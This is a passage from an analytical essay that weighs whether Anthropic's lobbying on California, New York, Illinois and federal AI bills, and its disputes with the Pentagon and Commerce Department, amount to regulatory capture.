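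The size of the campaign budgets does not prove influence either. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the midterms and treats it as an effort to buy favourable policy. The total combines donors who want opposite things, including Anthropic. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost in November. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the donations are evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but a critic would still have to name a rule that the donations weakened.

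SB 1047 is the only one of these bills that the opponents stopped, so its veto is the best candidate for capture. To call it that, a critic would have to argue that the amended bill would have served the public better than another year without a law, and that Newsom would have signed it if the companies had stayed out. The first claim is arguable, since SB 53, which replaced the bill, imposed lighter duties. The second would need evidence from the governor's office.

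## What Anthropic has won and lost through its advocacy

Pietsch quotes David Sacks as calling Anthropic "principally responsible" for state AI regulation. If Sacks is right, legislators would have passed fewer AI laws, or different ones, without the company.

### Who wrote the state laws

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 early in 2025, a few months after Governor Newsom vetoed the earlier bill. In July he added the transparency duties, drawing on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned. Anthropic had published its own transparency proposal only two days earlier, so Wiener could hardly have based his amendments on it, although the company may have talked to his office beforehand. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, five days before the final vote.

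Amodei credits Anthropic with only one provision of SB 53, an early version of the revenue exemption, which narrowed the law. Anthropic's endorsement may have mattered more, because when OpenAI and Meta lobby against a bill, a governor can point to a competitor that is willing to comply. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after a lukewarm letter from Amodei and signed SB 53 after a full endorsement. But SB 53 was also lighter and followed the advice of Newsom's experts, so it is impossible to say how much the endorsement helped.

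New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, before Anthropic had taken a position on it. Jack Clark complained at the time that its definitions were too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic didn't support the act until later that year, so its support can't have caused the legislature's vote. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53, and any influence Anthropic had in California may have reached New York that way.

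Anthropic's influence on the text of legislation is clearest in Illinois, where Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech sponsored SB 315. Requests from Anthropic helped shape the bill's audit provisions, as did requests from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that doesn't sell models. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against the bill, so it didn't need Anthropic's support to win a majority, though endorsements from Anthropic and OpenAI may help explain the unanimous vote.

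The Secure AI Project backed all three state laws, according to Transformer, and had its own reasons. Scott Wisor, who works there, said that stronger state laws give safety advocates "a stronger hand to play" when Congress considers preemption. That strategy doesn't depend on Anthropic's sales. It works against the company's wish for a uniform federal standard, because each stricter state law lets advocates demand more concessions in exchange for one.

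Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy", which suggests far more than three laws. OpenAI had counted 781 state AI bills by March 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes that have little to do with frontier models. When Sacks posted his accusation in October 2025, a governor had signed only one of the three laws, SB 53.

Amodei has written that Anthropic was "helping to pass" all three. Fudan University researchers read that passage partly as a message to investors before the share offering. So Sacks and Amodei both had reasons to make Anthropic sound influential, and "helping" fits the record much better than "principally responsible".

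### Results in Washington

Anthropic's largest federal success was the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Governors, state attorneys general and well over a hundred civil society groups also opposed the moratorium. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded heavily, told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements in favor of the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

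The moratorium failed after two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed to shorten it to five years and Blackburn then withdrew. She said that it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to strike it. MLex reports that Cruz had abandoned his plan by the time the Senate voted 99 to 1, so the margin probably exaggerates how many senators had opposed it all along. Blackburn, whose withdrawal decided the matter, gave reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, Anthropic's main subject.

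The White House tried again that autumn to secure a moratorium on state AI laws, through the annual defence bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. Congress passed the bill without the moratorium. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

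| Measure | What Anthropic wanted | Result | Others who wanted the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The amended bill, with reservations | Vetoed in September 2024 | Wiener and safety groups |
| Moratorium on state laws | Defeat | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 | Blackburn, Cantwell, governors, attorneys general |
| SB 53 | Passage | Signed in September 2025 | Wiener, Secure AI Project |
| RAISE Act | Passage, after early complaints | Signed in December 2025, then amended | Bores, Gounardes, Secure AI Project |
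| SB 315 | Passage, with changes to the audits | Signed in July 2026 | Edly-Allen, Didech, Secure AI Project, OpenAI |
| Federal safety law | Disclosure from 2025; testing and blocking power from June 2026 | None by early December 2026 | OpenAI, for mandatory rules |

Anthropic has succeeded most often when it asked for light rules or asked Congress not to interfere with state regulation. Nobody has enacted the more demanding measures it proposed in June 2026, such as mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities and a power to block models, so they can't yet be examples of successful capture.

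That could change in 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised FRONTIER Act would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, a subject Amodei had raised in September. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final bill would contain, and lawmakers had not decided whether it should override state law. Trump could also veto the bill. In September he said the government already had the powers it needed, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

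### The stalled Senate bill

The best evidence that Anthropic can affect federal law is a stalled bill. In October 2026 Punchbowl News reported that Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on the risks of advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, a summary for financial traders, attributes the claim to unnamed sources and includes no reply from the company.

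According to those sources, Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. The disclosure requirement would have added to Anthropic's duties, while withholding the injunction power would have limited the government's ability to stop its models. Anthropic had taken much the same position on SB 1047 in 2024. It also had a more recent reason to distrust Commerce, which had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

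If the account is right, three senators, including the majority leader, held back a bill because one company objected to how it would be enforced. That is considerable influence, and it supports the complaint about weak rules. It does little to support Sacks's argument, because a company that wanted the government to delay its competitors' models would have welcomed a standing power to do so.

The bill had stalled once before, which makes it harder to blame Anthropic alone. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had revived after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. By then, several laboratories and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce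 Committee, had raised concerns about it. By the end of the month the talks were at a standstill. Cruz described a dispute between the parties, saying in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

Reuters reported that senators in the September negotiations were debating a duty for developers to take reasonable care, tests by government auditors, a role for federal courts in blocking models, and limits on state law. Anthropic's AEGIS draft, last edited two weeks later, also relied on the courts and overrode some state law. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said in the reply reproduced by thezvi that the company wrote the draft for congressional offices already working on these issues. Anthropic may have persuaded the senators to involve the courts, or it may have copied a compromise they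 had reached without it.

### The Pentagon, the White House and the Commerce Department

Anthropic's relations with the executive branch were much worse. A Congressional Research Service report, summarised in MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, traces the break with the Pentagon to late December 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the technology was not reliable enough for either. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its contracts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) dates the formal decision,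 which relied on two statutes, to 3 March.

Anthropic sued over both designations. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California found the designation under one statute "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second statute doesn't require hostile intent, so it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during a military operation. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

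Neither court described this dispute as a consequence of Anthropic's calls for AI regulation, though the company's defenders might cite it as one. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising its position in contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court's majority found no connection to Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and blamed its refusal of a contract term. The case is much better evidence of what Anthropic will risk over the use of its models than of any harm it has suffered for supporting SB 53.

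The executive order of June 2026 looks more like a success for Anthropic. Under it, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers who volunteer give the government 30 days of access before release and become "trusted partners". Alberto argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the order generalises what Anthropic already did with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first showed only to selected partners, including the government. He expects business customers and investors to treat laboratories without the trusted label as second-class.

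Mythos Preview probably influenced the White House, but frightening officials with a real capability is a poor example of capture. British government testers also found the model's cyber abilities unusually strong. The order is voluntary, while Anthropic was asking for mandatory tests. Google and OpenAI can earn the same label, and Alberto names no company that has lost a customer because it lacked the label.

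He also claims that Anthropic and the Pentagon are only pretending to feud while an oligopoly forms. That was already hard to believe when he wrote in early June. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. It applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

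The order came one day after Amodei called for a federal power to block dangerous models. Fudan University researchers report that officials worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic played down the danger once the government acted against its own product. The company could answer that it had asked for outside testing against published criteria, and that Commerce had used an export control instead.

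#### Whether a company treated this way can have captured its regulator

Anthropic hasn't captured the federal executive, since the Commerce Department shut down the company's best models and the White House ordered every agency to stop using its products. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also criticized the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, which it called "moat-digging".

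The executive branch was divided over Anthropic, however. In May, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the government was reportedly negotiating a new contract for classified use, including by the National Security Agency. According to Transformer, the new terms would leave out the "all lawful use" clause and forbid using the model on Americans' data. Some officials were apparently willing to accept conditions much like those that had led others to blacklist the company.

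The Pentagon and the Commerce Department don't administer the rules that Sacks first complained about. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and New York's financial regulator will supervise the RAISE Act. Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers capture in a legislature, even when no agency is involved. A company with little support in the White House might even put more effort into the states, and Anthropic's critics could say it did. Its bad relations with Trump therefore don't refute the charge. The charge fails on influence because the state laws had other authors and supporters.

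### What the costs and benefits say about motive

Sacks, Anthropic's chief accuser, has been inconsistent about the company's intent. In March 2026 he conceded that ideology might explain its positions, rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a partisan site sympathetic to him. If ideology does explain them, he has a policy disagreement with Anthropic but no case of capture, because capture requires the company to seek its own advantage. By August he was again accusing it of regulatory capture.

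The investor Gavin Baker made a claim that comes closer to evidence of intent. Fortune (2026) reports that, on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This is hearsay from unnamed people. Even if Amodei said it, he was predicting how far AI would take his company, and the remark doesn't mention regulation.

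Trump's theory contradicts Sacks's. He wrote in September that the regulation the industry's leaders wanted would, if strongly implemented, "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic is asking for rules that would ruin it, which is the opposite of regulatory capture.

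Anthropic's defenders usually cite what it has given up as evidence of good motives. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about 4 per cent of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic also told the court that business partners were reconsidering their contracts, Axios' *AI+ Government* reports. But the dispute also brought publicity. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, while some users deleted ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's own Pentagon agreement, according to MeriTalk. Nobody has published an estimate of whether the new customers were worth more than the lost contracts.

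Even a reliable total of Anthropic's gains and losses wouldn't establish its motive, because a choice can make or lose money regardless of why a company made it. It is more useful to compare how likely a company acting on conviction and one seeking only profit would have been to make the same choice, given what Anthropic knew at the time.

A sacrifice that also makes good advertising is weak evidence of conviction. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a company acting on conviction would refuse the Pentagon's terms 80 per cent of the time, and one that cared only about profit would refuse 40 per cent of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then think it two-thirds likely that Anthropic acted on conviction when it refused. But if the profit-driven company could foresee the publicity, it might refuse 70 per cent of the time, and the probability that Anthropic acted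 on conviction would fall to 53 per cent.

The June suspension is even weaker evidence of motive, because Anthropic didn't choose it. The company may have expected the White House to resent its support for state laws, but it had no obvious reason to expect an export control on its own products. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, but Alberto fairly objects that it could have withheld the model without publicising what it could do, and that by doing both it got credit for restraint and attention from investors. The publicity also had a safety purpose, because it alerted banks and software companies to the need to fix their systems.

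A company's private requests are better evidence, because it can't expect public credit for them. Lawsuits sometimes make such requests public. The Pentagon case put emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, on the court record. FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reports that Lin said at a July hearing that the record had, if anything, "gotten worse for the government". The emails concern military contracts, however, and no comparable set of documents about Anthropic's lobbying on state laws has become public.

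For federal legislation, the closest substitutes are the AEGIS draft and the objections that Punchbowl's sources described, neither of which Anthropic published itself. In both, the company accepted public disclosure and tried to limit the government's power to stop its models. Neither contains a request aimed at smaller competitors, apart from the draft's low computing threshold for its lower tier. Judging by these private requests, Anthropic seems to want to keep control of its own models, either because it distrusts this administration or because it would rather not have a strong regulator at all.
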